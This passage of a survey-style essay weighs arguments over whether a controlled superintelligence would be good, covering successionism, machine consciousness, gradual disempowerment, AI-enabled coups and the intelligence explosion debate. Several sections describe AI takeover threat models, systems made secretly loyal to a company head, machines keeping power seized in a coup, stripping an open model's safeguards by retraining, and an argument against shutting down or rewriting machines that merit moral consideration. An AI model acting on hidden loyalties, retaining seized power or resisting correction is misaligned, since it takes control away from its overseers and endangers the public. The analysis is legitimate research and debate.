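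The story supports machine consciousness only for readers who already think the patient would stay conscious. The patient's reports could not confirm this, because a program that copied the brain's behaviour perfectly would give the same reports with or without any feeling. The machine in the story would also be a close copy of a human brain, whereas a superintelligence trained in some other way might solve the same problems by different means. Its reports would be little help either, since a system that has learned to write from people will describe feelings whether or not it has them.

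Successionists can add that feelings evolved because they were useful, and that machines facing similar problems may develop them for the same reason. This is possible, but the argument applies to pain at least as much as to pleasure, as in Sotala and Gloor's example of worker programs that suffer.

If machines can feel, controlling them becomes harder to defend. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that a morally acceptable course of AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration, which they think would be extremely challenging. Confining a machine, rewriting its goals and switching it off are ordinary precautions when it is a tool, but could be serious wrongs if it merits moral consideration. Successionists can use this conflict to argue against guidance that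 relies on control. But it is an equally good reason not to create such machines until people know how to treat them, since holding off wrongs none of them.

### Whether their goals would produce anything of worth

In his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". For example, a mind that shared every human value except the wish for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Since most possible goals differ from human ones in many respects, Yudkowsky expected nearly all of them to lead to pointless futures.

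*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* traces such low estimates to a stereotype of unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser or a mind with random preferences. It cites a Twitter poll as evidence that this stereotype plays a major role in why many effective altruists expect so little from unaligned AI. Developers train real systems on human writing and select them for being useful to people, so their goals are not random, and even misaligned systems might have recognisable interests.

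This is a fair objection to treating goals as random. But by Yudkowsky's reasoning, machines with partly human goals could still produce a future with little value, because even a near miss can lose most of it. How much would be lost is uncertain. A Twitter poll about why people believe something cannot show whether they are right. The experiments by Del Pinal and colleagues give more support to deliberate guidance than to leaving the result to chance.

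The essay from Forethought responds to the related worry that machines pursuing the good would create a world alien to human values. A future under human control is likely to be far from ideal in many respects, so a handover only has to lead to something better than that. Human values will also change greatly over long periods whatever happens. And many philosophers hold that whatever people would want after ideal reflection is objectively valuable. If they are right, people might eventually endorse the alien future. These replies are reasonable if the machines really are pursuing the good, but they give no reason to expect that machines would do so without guidance.

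Bostrom (2024) argued in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humanity probably shares the cosmos with far more powerful beings, such as advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation, or gods. Those beings may have norms, and he thought that people have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligence that respects those norms. Similarly, someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train may have a moral reason to leave the window open if everyone else has asked for that, even if they are strong enough to shut it. On this view, it could be arrogant to insist that human wishes prevail everywhere.

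Bostrom's argument makes human control less important, but guidance is still necessary because someone would have to design the machine to be a good cosmic citizen. Nobody knows what norms such a citizen would follow. Bostrom suggested humility and warned that a hard maximising attitude might be wrong. This warning is a problem for anyone who would replace humanity to maximise welfare.

### What successors would owe to people now alive

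Even excellent successors might have no right to displace people. If a doctor could let a patient die and use the saved resources to create a much happier person, most people would say the patient still had a claim to treatment. Philosophers who think only total welfare matters have trouble explaining that claim, which others take as a reason to reject their theory.

Shiller's proposal avoids the worst form of the objection if humanity dies out because people choose not to have children. But many people want children and grandchildren, and care about their country, language or religion continuing. If only some people stopped having children, humanity would not die out, and making the others stop would require coercion. Shiller's argument requires the harm to living people to be comparatively small, and with coercion it would not be.

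*Safe AI and moral AI* argues that making AI safe and making it moral are different goals, and that avoiding large-scale harm should take precedence when they conflict. That rule would stop a machine from replacing people even if the machine had good moral reasons to think replacement was best. A successionist could object that the rule protects those who already exist by preventing much better lives. The rule is still sensible while neither people nor machines can be confident that replacement is best, because delaying it unnecessarily would do far less harm than causing extinction by mistake.

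### Who could make the choice

Faggella's definition depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, but the world's eight billion people would have different preferences. A machine that one engineer considered a worthy heir might seem like a murderer to most people. Häggström's demand for consent is especially important here because the builders would be accepting human replacement as a good result rather than just risking it.

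Some successionists answer that the objection is a form of prejudice. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of being speciesist, or biased in favour of his own species. But a person can believe that machine minds matter as much as human ones and still deny that a company may replace humans with machines, just as equal moral worth does not entitle one nation to replace another.

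Sutton answers that nobody is in charge of history, and that every generation shapes the next without asking its ancestors or descendants. In the 2025 interview, he preferred voluntary change to imposed change. But if succession is inevitable, telling people to welcome it has no effect on whether it happens. The voluntary change he prefers also requires that people be able to refuse, which takes the kind of control over AI that successionists say is unnecessary.

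In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argued that working on AI while recognising its risks is painful, and that ideas which present human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable spread because they relieve this pain. This may help explain why some engineers find the view comforting, but it does not show that the view is false. The appeal of believing that one is saving the world could be explained in a similar way.

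### How often the theme comes up

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) mapped arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which interviews prominent scientists, executives and writers. The September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's statements into a conclusion and the premises behind it, and a third compared the two versions and produced the final one. The models then grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story, and the researchers matched the stories of optimists and pessimists by hand.

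One of five underlying questions about existential risk was whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. It accounted for 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic chains of reasoning, about a sixth of the catalogue's chains on existential risk, but speakers welcomed human replacement in far fewer of them. The most common optimistic story, with six chains from five speakers, was that AI would save people from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. In another four chains, machines would carry life and the human legacy into space even if biological humans died. In seven pessimistic chains from six speakers, AI would make people obsolete and become the successor species, and in three, a world without consciousness would have no value.

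The podcast's guests are not a random sample of experts, and a few episodes can change such small numbers. The method may also understate disagreement about whether extinction is bad. Truong and colleagues found that disputes over existential risk usually began with forecasts or causes, and only 11% began with differences in values. But in their 2025 version, speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated, and the models added what seemed necessary to make each argument coherent. In one published example, they added with 100% confidence the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. This matched the view of the speaker, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who fears that outcome, but the same assumption would hide the disagreement if a guest shared Moravec's view.

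## Why a controlled superintelligence could still leave people worse off

If every machine did what its owner intended, machines could not take over, but most people might still lose their influence, either to institutions that no longer needed them or to a few owners of obedient machines. Alignment, which people who want humans to keep control of the future often treat as the main task, might therefore not be enough to protect most people's influence. Even people who kept their influence might find success worth less than they had hoped. Some of these dangers only add to the requirements for safe guidance. Others lower G, the value of success, even if everything goes to plan, and so reduce the risk worth taking.

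### How people could lose influence without a machine rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. The systems also need people to keep them running, which gives even a greedy employer or a dictator some reason to treat people well. In the United States, wages equal about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Companies sell coffee that people like because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their work.

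AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complicated ones. If AI eventually did almost all mental work better and more cheaply, workers would have nowhere to move. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push decisions towards machines. The same competition would press owners to replace their human staff, even if they preferred to keep them. Students would have less reason to spend years learning a profession that machines might soon take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would speed up the change. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task, so years of rising pay would not prove that workers were safe.

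Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged many states to build schools and extend the vote. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the same might be true of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Such a state could also replace its police and soldiers with machines that never refused an order, and use surveillance to stop protests before they began.

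Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that destroyed the communities that held it would tend to disappear with them. This limit would weaken if machines wrote, recommended and read much of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make models from other companies behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

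A healthy government could respond to a failing economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a generous income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Each time a system such as the economy or the government stopped relying on people, people would find it harder to use the other systems to protect themselves.

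In the milder version of this future, people are richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy and understand little of what it does. In the severe version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford food. The severe version is clearly a catastrophe, but the milder one is harder to classify. Someone who judges outcomes only by the length and comfort of life, as Bostrom does in his 2026 model, might prefer it to the present. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss because humanity could no longer choose what to do with its resources.

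Alignment alone looks much less adequate if people gradually losing control of their institutions counts as a catastrophe. Suppose alignment work cuts the risk of catastrophe at launch from 30% to 5%, but a successful launch still carries a 20% chance of this gradual loss. The total probability of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%. Someone who accepts a risk of up to 50% would still build the superintelligence, but 24% is too high for someone whose limit is 15%. If better institutions could prevent the gradual loss of control, guidance must cover institutions as well as machines.

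### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include the feedback that makes the problem worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down. People argue about what a new technology means, form movements and fight over it rather than simply absorbing it. Jedlička borrows historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. The local votes against data centres in the American elections of November 2026 are a small example of such resistance.

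Expectations can also change the outcome. A rumour that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money and bring it down. A widespread belief that AI will soon make workers powerless could likewise start a political conflict long before AI can actually do so. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity. It might protect people, but it might also produce violence or hasty laws. If he is right, the gradual scenario is less predictable, but not necessarily safer.

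The main difficulty with relying on resistance is timing. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a mass protest works partly because soldiers may refuse to shoot. People would lose both advantages once machines had replaced workers and soldiers, so they would need to secure their position earlier, while AI was still making most of them richer and the danger seemed remote.

Existing societies offer some encouragement. Democracies spend large sums on pensioners, who do little paid work. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Neither example is a full test, because pensioners have votes and the workers who support them expect to grow old, and Norway still needs its citizens to teach, nurse and pay taxes. But both suggest that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced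 them.

Aligned machines might help to defend democratic institutions. A user could ask an honest AI system whether a new law would reduce her influence in twenty years and get a truthful answer. This would help people who would otherwise lose power without noticing. It would help less when competition drives people's choices. A factory owner may know that replacing her workers weakens democracy and do it anyway, because a rival will undercut her if she refuses. To solve that problem, the machines would also have to help people negotiate agreements and check that everyone kept them.

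Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. Delegates would still need resources, though, and a large company with a million of them would have more influence than a citizen with one, even if every delegate were equally loyal. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking how many important decisions machines make, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight, and making laws easier to understand. They admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan, and that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), in its discussion of gradual loss of control, likewise places much of the remedy in how societies adopt AI and meet people's basic needs, rather than in the machines themselves.

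Estimates of the danger are little more than personal judgements. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control in a way that leads to extinction. This is in addition to the risk of a sudden takeover. No past society has lived without human labour, so nobody can check such a figure against experience.

### How obedient machines could help a few people seize power

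Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it, but obedient AI would also help people who wanted to seize power. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups, because a small group with enough capable machines would not need thousands of people to cooperate.

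One person or a small group could use a controlled superintelligence to seize power in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that were openly loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, and that loyalty might survive as the systems helped to train their successors and as armies and ministries adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and set millions of copies to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy, with no rival able to match them.

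Solving alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent any of this, and could make a coup more attractive, because few people would try to seize a country with machines that might turn on them. Suppose alignment research cut the risk of a machine takeover from 20% to 10% but raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 12%. The total risk would still be 22%. How bad the dictatorship was compared with a machine takeover would depend on whether the dictator kept most people alive and comfortable.

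A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* doubts that a human coup and a machine takeover are such clear alternatives. Someone attempting a coup would have to trust machines with enormous power and could not easily use other people to monitor them. If the machines had goals of their own, they would have an excellent opportunity to keep the power they had seized. A coup could therefore make a machine takeover more likely.

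Under the proposed safeguards, developers could train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for secret loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several institutions so that no single group controls them. Governments could require military AI to put the law above any commander's orders, and could divide control of it among several bodies. A machine that refuses illegal orders is less obedient, which revives the conflict Del Pinal and colleagues found between moral and controllable machines. But refusing to take part in a coup requires much less independence than acting on a complete moral theory. These measures broaden what "guided" must mean, but they give no reason to think a successful singularity would be bad.

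### Nielsen's case that alignment can hasten disaster

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) says both camps in the usual debate pay too much attention to whether machines will escape control. He thinks the main danger is the power superintelligence gives to whoever uses it, whether a person or a machine.

Nielsen argues that deep knowledge of nature is useful for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and materials, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that searched for useful truths would also find dangerous ones. One of these might be what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the broader possibility that some technology would destroy any civilisation that discovered it.

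Companies could train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that this would protect the world for long. Armies, open-source developers and criminals would set different limits or none. He cites an experiment in which Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to remove its caution about biological weapons. People can also agree more easily on what makes a system good at discovering facts than on which facts it should withhold.

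Nielsen then argues that alignment research can make the danger arrive sooner. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Researchers had hoped the method would help with safety, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and the product's success attracted huge investment in more powerful systems. Companies will pay for this kind of safety because it helps sell their products. They have much less reason to pay for treaties, inspections or defences against new weapons, which protect everyone whether or not they are customers.

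The claim about timing is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without this research. A rude but capable chatbot might also have attracted investors, only a little later. Nielsen does not want people to build unaligned machines. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is necessary but won't win races on its own. He thinks additional effort would do the most good if it went to institutions and defensive technology outside the AI companies.

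The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence dominated the world, everything would depend on its alignment. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be one goal among several and that companies would supply plenty of it anyway. He also thought that alignment work had so far made such a takeover less likely, but sooner if it did happen. Nielsen's reply depends on companies supplying the right kind of alignment. Training that makes a chatbot pleasant may do little to control a machine able to dominate the world, and companies may neglect the harder research for the same reason they neglect treaties.

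Aligned machines could also protect people against weapons, for example by designing vaccines or finding weaknesses in computer networks before attackers do. Nielsen agrees that societies usually solve the problems new technologies create, but he worries that defence can cost much more than attack. One person can start a fire without spending anything, while an estimate he cites found that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost $55 billion to fire. Such spending has made fire tolerable, but it would not be enough against a weapon that needed to succeed only once.

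Bostrom's simplest 2026 model assumes that a successful launch leaves people with a very low death rate of one in 1,400 a year. The table adds a hypothetical yearly risk that everyone dies because powerful AI is in many hands, a risk that would not exist without superintelligence. It then compares the resulting life expectancy with the 40 years Bostrom assumes people would have otherwise.

| New yearly risk after a successful launch | Life expectancy after success | Acceptable risk at launch |
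|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 0.1% | 583 years | 93% |
| 1% | 93 years | 57% |
| 2% | 48 years | 17% |
| 2.5% | 39 years | None |

A superintelligence that created a new risk of 2.5% a year would shorten lives on average, even if its launch were certain to succeed. Anyone who thinks the danger is that large and that nobody can reduce it can therefore use Nielsen's argument to reject the claim that safe guidance is enough to make the singularity desirable. For everyone else, the argument implies that guidance must also include controlling dangerous technologies.

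### A world in which nobody needs to do anything

Suppose machines are safe, power is widely shared and no weapon threatens anyone. Bostrom (2024) asked in *Deep Utopia* what people would then do with their lives. He distinguished a world in which nobody needs a job from one in which nobody needs to make any effort.

In the first, people have no paid work but still have plenty to do. They bring up children, exercise to stay healthy, study to learn, and cook or shop to get what they want. In the second, technology has taken over these tasks too. A drug makes people fit without exercise, a device adds knowledge directly to the brain, and a robot looks after children more patiently than their parents can. People would achieve any goal better by leaving it to a machine. Bostrom calls this a "post-instrumental" world, because people no longer have reasons to do one thing as a means to another.

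He thinks several goods would survive. The most obvious is pleasure, which technology could make far deeper and more reliable. Another is the quality of what people experience, such as a real understanding of beauty or truth, because bliss alone might be rather empty. People could also do things for their own sake, since someone who loves walking in the hills would not be better off if a machine walked there for her.

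Games could also give people reasons to make an effort. A golfer chooses the goal of getting a ball into a hole by hitting it with clubs, and a robot that dropped the ball in would not achieve that goal. Bostrom thinks people could give themselves or one another much more demanding purposes of this kind. Other purposes would survive without anyone inventing them. If a man wants his friend to write him a song, a better song from a machine will not satisfy him. People might likewise want to keep promises, honour their ancestors or follow traditions that require their own participation.

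This is a strong answer to the fear that life would contain nothing worth doing, but it does not restore the experience of being needed. A surgeon can be proud that her patient would have died without her, and golf offers nothing similar. People could reserve some important work for humans, but they would have to accept worse results. If a human surgeon lost more patients than a machine would, some people would die to give her work meaning. Good guidance could not preserve both her importance and her patients' best chance of survival.

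Losing necessary work directly lowers G for people who place great value on being needed, though how far is uncertain. Many retired people are happy without a job, but they may look back on useful careers, and their families may still rely on them. People who now lack food or medicine would gain enormously from a future without serious illness or poverty, so the loss of necessary work would have to be very great to make them prefer the present.

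### Agar's case against becoming much more than human

People might try to keep up with superintelligent machines by changing themselves. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their technology, and in Bostrom's world without effort, people can redesign their bodies and minds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar is far more worried about this than about the control problem, which he expects further AI research to solve. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued against raising human abilities far beyond anything people can now achieve, which he called radical enhancement, but he did not object to more modest improvements.

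His central idea is that some experiences are valuable for one kind of being and not for another. A parent's pride in a child's first steps, or the satisfaction of finishing a marathon, depends on human limits. Someone with a far greater mind might have other satisfactions, but people today have no reason to want them in place of the ones they care about. On this view, a person could become more capable by every objective measure and still lose most of what made her life good.

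Agar also feared that some enhancements would kill people, because a computer copy that replaced someone's brain might not be conscious. Someone who accepted such a procedure might lose everything, while someone who refused would give up extra abilities but could still benefit from medicine. He also thought very long lives could be disappointing. A person with a thousand years ahead of her would lose far more in a fatal accident than people do now, so she might give up driving, mountaineering and other ordinary risks.

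The usual reply is that people are attached to whatever they happen to have. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test for this bias in 2006. Someone who thinks greater intelligence would be bad should say whether less would be good and, if not, explain why the present level is best. Agar can answer that human values fit human abilities, so a large move in either direction would damage them. But adults rarely regret having outgrown their childhood toys.

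Agar's argument lowers G only if a singularity leads people to change themselves radically. A government could keep enhancement voluntary, but that may not last if people without enhancements cannot find partners, influence or protection. Agar also warned that enhanced people might tyrannise the rest. Preventing that requires limits on power, which are again part of guidance, but his argument about human goods applies even when everyone chooses freely.

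### How a wonderful future could still fall short

The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, has almost the opposite worry, that people will be content with a pleasant future when a much better one was possible. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express this by treating the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. Surviving (S) is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if people do avoid that loss, which MacAskill measures as a share of the best future they could feasibly reach.

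In MacAskill's example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of its potential. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general the ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F)/((1 − S)F).

It reaches 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%. A small improvement in quality can matter as much as safety. With S at 80%, raising F from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as eliminating the risk.

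The example depends on the claim that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be poor compared with the best possible one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend this claim by describing a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in peace and freedom, all wonderfully happy, with nature restored and hardly any suffering among animals or machines. They argue that even this society could miss most of the achievable value, for instance because it might be tiny compared with a civilisation that filled a galaxy. A similar society might also misunderstand well-being and fill the world with blissful minds that never learn, grow or choose anything, or it might give digital beings too few rights or too many.

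History gives some support to this worry. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals cruelly, often without seeing that these things were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that, according to nearly every moral outlook, the present world has some enormous fault, such as factory farming, abortion, extreme inequality or the loss of religious faith. At most a few of these outlooks can be entirely right, and people in any future society could be as mistaken as their ancestors were.

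Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future is the product of many factors, so one bad flaw can ruin it. Suppose there are seven factors, and a society scores 90% on six of them and 10% on the seventh. Multiplying the scores gives only about 5% of the possible value, while averaging them gives 79%, which few people would call a failure. Multiplying is reasonable for some pairs of factors, since a huge population adds nothing good if its members are miserable. It is less obviously reasonable for others, such as beauty and freedom.

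Moorhouse and MacAskill count one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the second for certain. So if common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best futures, a 60% chance of one of those futures and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of the utopia. They say this does not mean that anyone should choose the gamble, because imposing such risks on others may be wrong. Most people living in the utopia would surely refuse it. On a person-affecting view they would have good reason to, since a galaxy of additional happy people would not improve their own lives.

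MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody may know how to improve the quality of the far future, whereas safety research has a fairly clear target. He suggests preventing a few people from concentrating power, giving AI good values as well as making it accept correction, and taking care over decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. He would aim for what he calls viatopia rather than choose an ideal society now. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and people can still change direction. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* thinks solving alignment would probably bring nearly the best possible future anyway. That might be true if wise people directed the machines, but an aligned machine could also give its owners exactly what they asked for without correcting their moral mistakes.

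Success would still be better than not building superintelligence. A common-sense utopia would be far better than the present, so G stays above B even if G is only a tenth of what it might have been. The argument matters more for deciding when to launch. Suppose a launch now has a 90% chance of producing a future worth 10, for an average of 9. If waiting carried a 5% chance of disaster but doubled the quality of a successful future, the average would be 0.95 × 0.9 × 20, or about 17. Waiting would be worthwhile even if it made the launch no safer, as long as people used the time to improve institutions and values.

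### Whether intelligence helps a species to last

A more basic doubt is whether adding to the world's intelligence is a good idea. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) points out that supporters of advanced AI take the value of general intelligence for granted, mostly because humans have done so well with it. The human record is very short on the timescale of evolution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million and cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, for at least 2.7 billion.

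Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. When an asteroid killed off the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Researchers who study these events do not list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive. Mammals evolved larger brains only afterwards. Living mammal species with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction, partly because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young.

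Klotz's most important claim is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that uses it. Within 10,000 years of inventing agriculture, people had built nuclear weapons. Like Nielsen, he thinks any ability to change the world on a large scale can also destroy it, so even a perfectly aligned machine would bring the same danger. He concludes that people who want to build such machines should have to show that the risks are manageable.

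The comparison with horseshoe crabs is somewhat unfair because it sets a whole group of related species against a single one, and a typical mammal species lasts only about a million years, regardless of its intelligence. Endangered mammals with large brains are mostly in danger from people, so their endangerment is weak evidence about how intelligence fares in general. Cyanobacteria may be a counterexample to the claim that only intelligence is self-destructive. They released the oxygen that transformed the atmosphere, and some geologists think this caused an ice age that covered most of the Earth. Klotz acknowledges that people can observe only the simple lineages that survived, and that three hundred thousand years of evidence is not enough to settle the question.

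He also accepts that survival is not the only thing of value. Few people would choose to be crabs instead of humans just because the crab species would last longer. Intelligence might also help a species survive, for example by letting it deflect an asteroid, but Klotz replies that people have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them.

The argument is also a limited guide to whether to build superintelligence. Humans are already intelligent enough to destroy themselves, so if Klotz is right, a future without superintelligence is dangerous too, and B falls along with G. The choice depends on whether superintelligent machines would create new dangers faster than they removed old ones, which nobody can learn from the fossil record.

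## Critics who reject the forecast or the ideology behind the claim

Most people who argue about building superintelligence assume that it may come and that it would be a sharp break in history. Some critics reject this forecast. Others think talk of a wonderful or terrible singularity mainly helps the companies that build AI. A person can hold either objection without the other, since a forecast that helps these companies may still be true.

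### Whether machine intelligence would explode

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) concedes more than many sceptics do by accepting, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

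Ordinary exponential growth would be too slow to produce a singularity. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if the quantity doubles every two years. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. World population also seemed to grow hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and in a famous 1960 model it became infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion.

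Thorstad expects growth in machine intelligence to slow too, partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. Machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

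Bottlenecks would slow growth as well. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also has physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits that draw too much power overheat.

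Moore's law may help defenders of the forecast more than Thorstad allows, however, because harder problems need not slow growth if the growth also supplies more researchers. About 21 doublings fit into those 43 years, so the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly two-million-fold while the effort behind each doubling grew only eighteenfold. Eighteen is about the fifth root of two million, so if machines had done the research, and their skill at it had grown only as the fifth root of the number of transistors, they could have kept the doublings going without any extra people. The result would have been steady exponential growth rather than an explosion, and somebody would still have had to build the factories in time.

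Thorstad also doubts that extra computing power brings a matching increase in intelligence. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found exponential increases in computing led only to linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence rose in step with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

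Whether progress in games looks linear or exponential depends on the unit of measurement. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time. Progress can also look exponential when researchers measure it by how long a skilled person would take to do the programming tasks that AI can complete. Thorstad challenges supporters to name a measure that grows exponentially. They can, but they must also show that it tracks the ability to design better AI, and performance on programming tasks with clear right answers may not track that ability.

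### Two arguments for an explosion

Chalmers's 2010 argument assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing invented a computer while an average person invents nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement. The example also equates intelligence with design skill, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

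Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Let I be the machine's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose the machine does the design work itself, with an effort proportional to I. How I grows then depends on how recalcitrance changes. Every machine in the table starts improving at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

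| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Type of growth | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Hyperbolic | Just under 1 year |
| Stays constant | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| Rises with the square root of I | Quadratic | 61 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | Linear | 999 years |

Bostrom's intelligence explosion depends on falling recalcitrance, meaning that machines become easier to improve as they grow more intelligent. He assumed that machine capacity had doubled every 18 months while human effort stayed roughly constant, which he considered roughly consistent with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and that doubling hardware capacity does not double intelligence. On his reading of the history, recalcitrance has been rising, so growth would be slower than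 exponential.

Thorstad finds some of Bostrom's other suggestions plausible but too modest to produce an intelligence explosion. For example, engineers could probably speed up the first computer copy of a human brain quite easily, but they would soon run out of simple improvements. A machine could absorb the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight in software might be enough. Thorstad thinks this just restates the hope for an explosion, without evidence that it is likely.

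### What is left if the growth is slow

Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt an explosion within months, but he doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible. If machines can approach the human level, slower progress might still carry them far beyond it over several decades. He acknowledges that newer arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an explosion, but he says their proponents would still have to explain how one machine could dominate the world when its rivals had time to compete and people had time to react. They would also have to show that ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion could destroy humanity, which even all existing nuclear weapons probably couldn't do. And they would have to justify acting now instead of leaving the problem to later generations, who will be richer and know more.

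If Thorstad is right, the conditional claim becomes less urgent, but it may still be true. Guidance would be easier because people could correct mistakes along the way, as Agar expects. The hoped-for benefits would also arrive later. Thorstad notes that cryonic freezing becomes a worse purchase the longer the singularity takes, since the company storing the body may go out of business first. The same delay weakens Bostrom's 2026 case for haste, because people who die before the machine arrives would not gain the 1,400 years.

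A small chance of an intelligence explosion could still justify precautions. Someone who gives it a 5% probability, and thinks an unguided one would end in catastrophe half the time, faces a 2.5% risk of catastrophe, which is above the 2% limit Aaronson set for himself.

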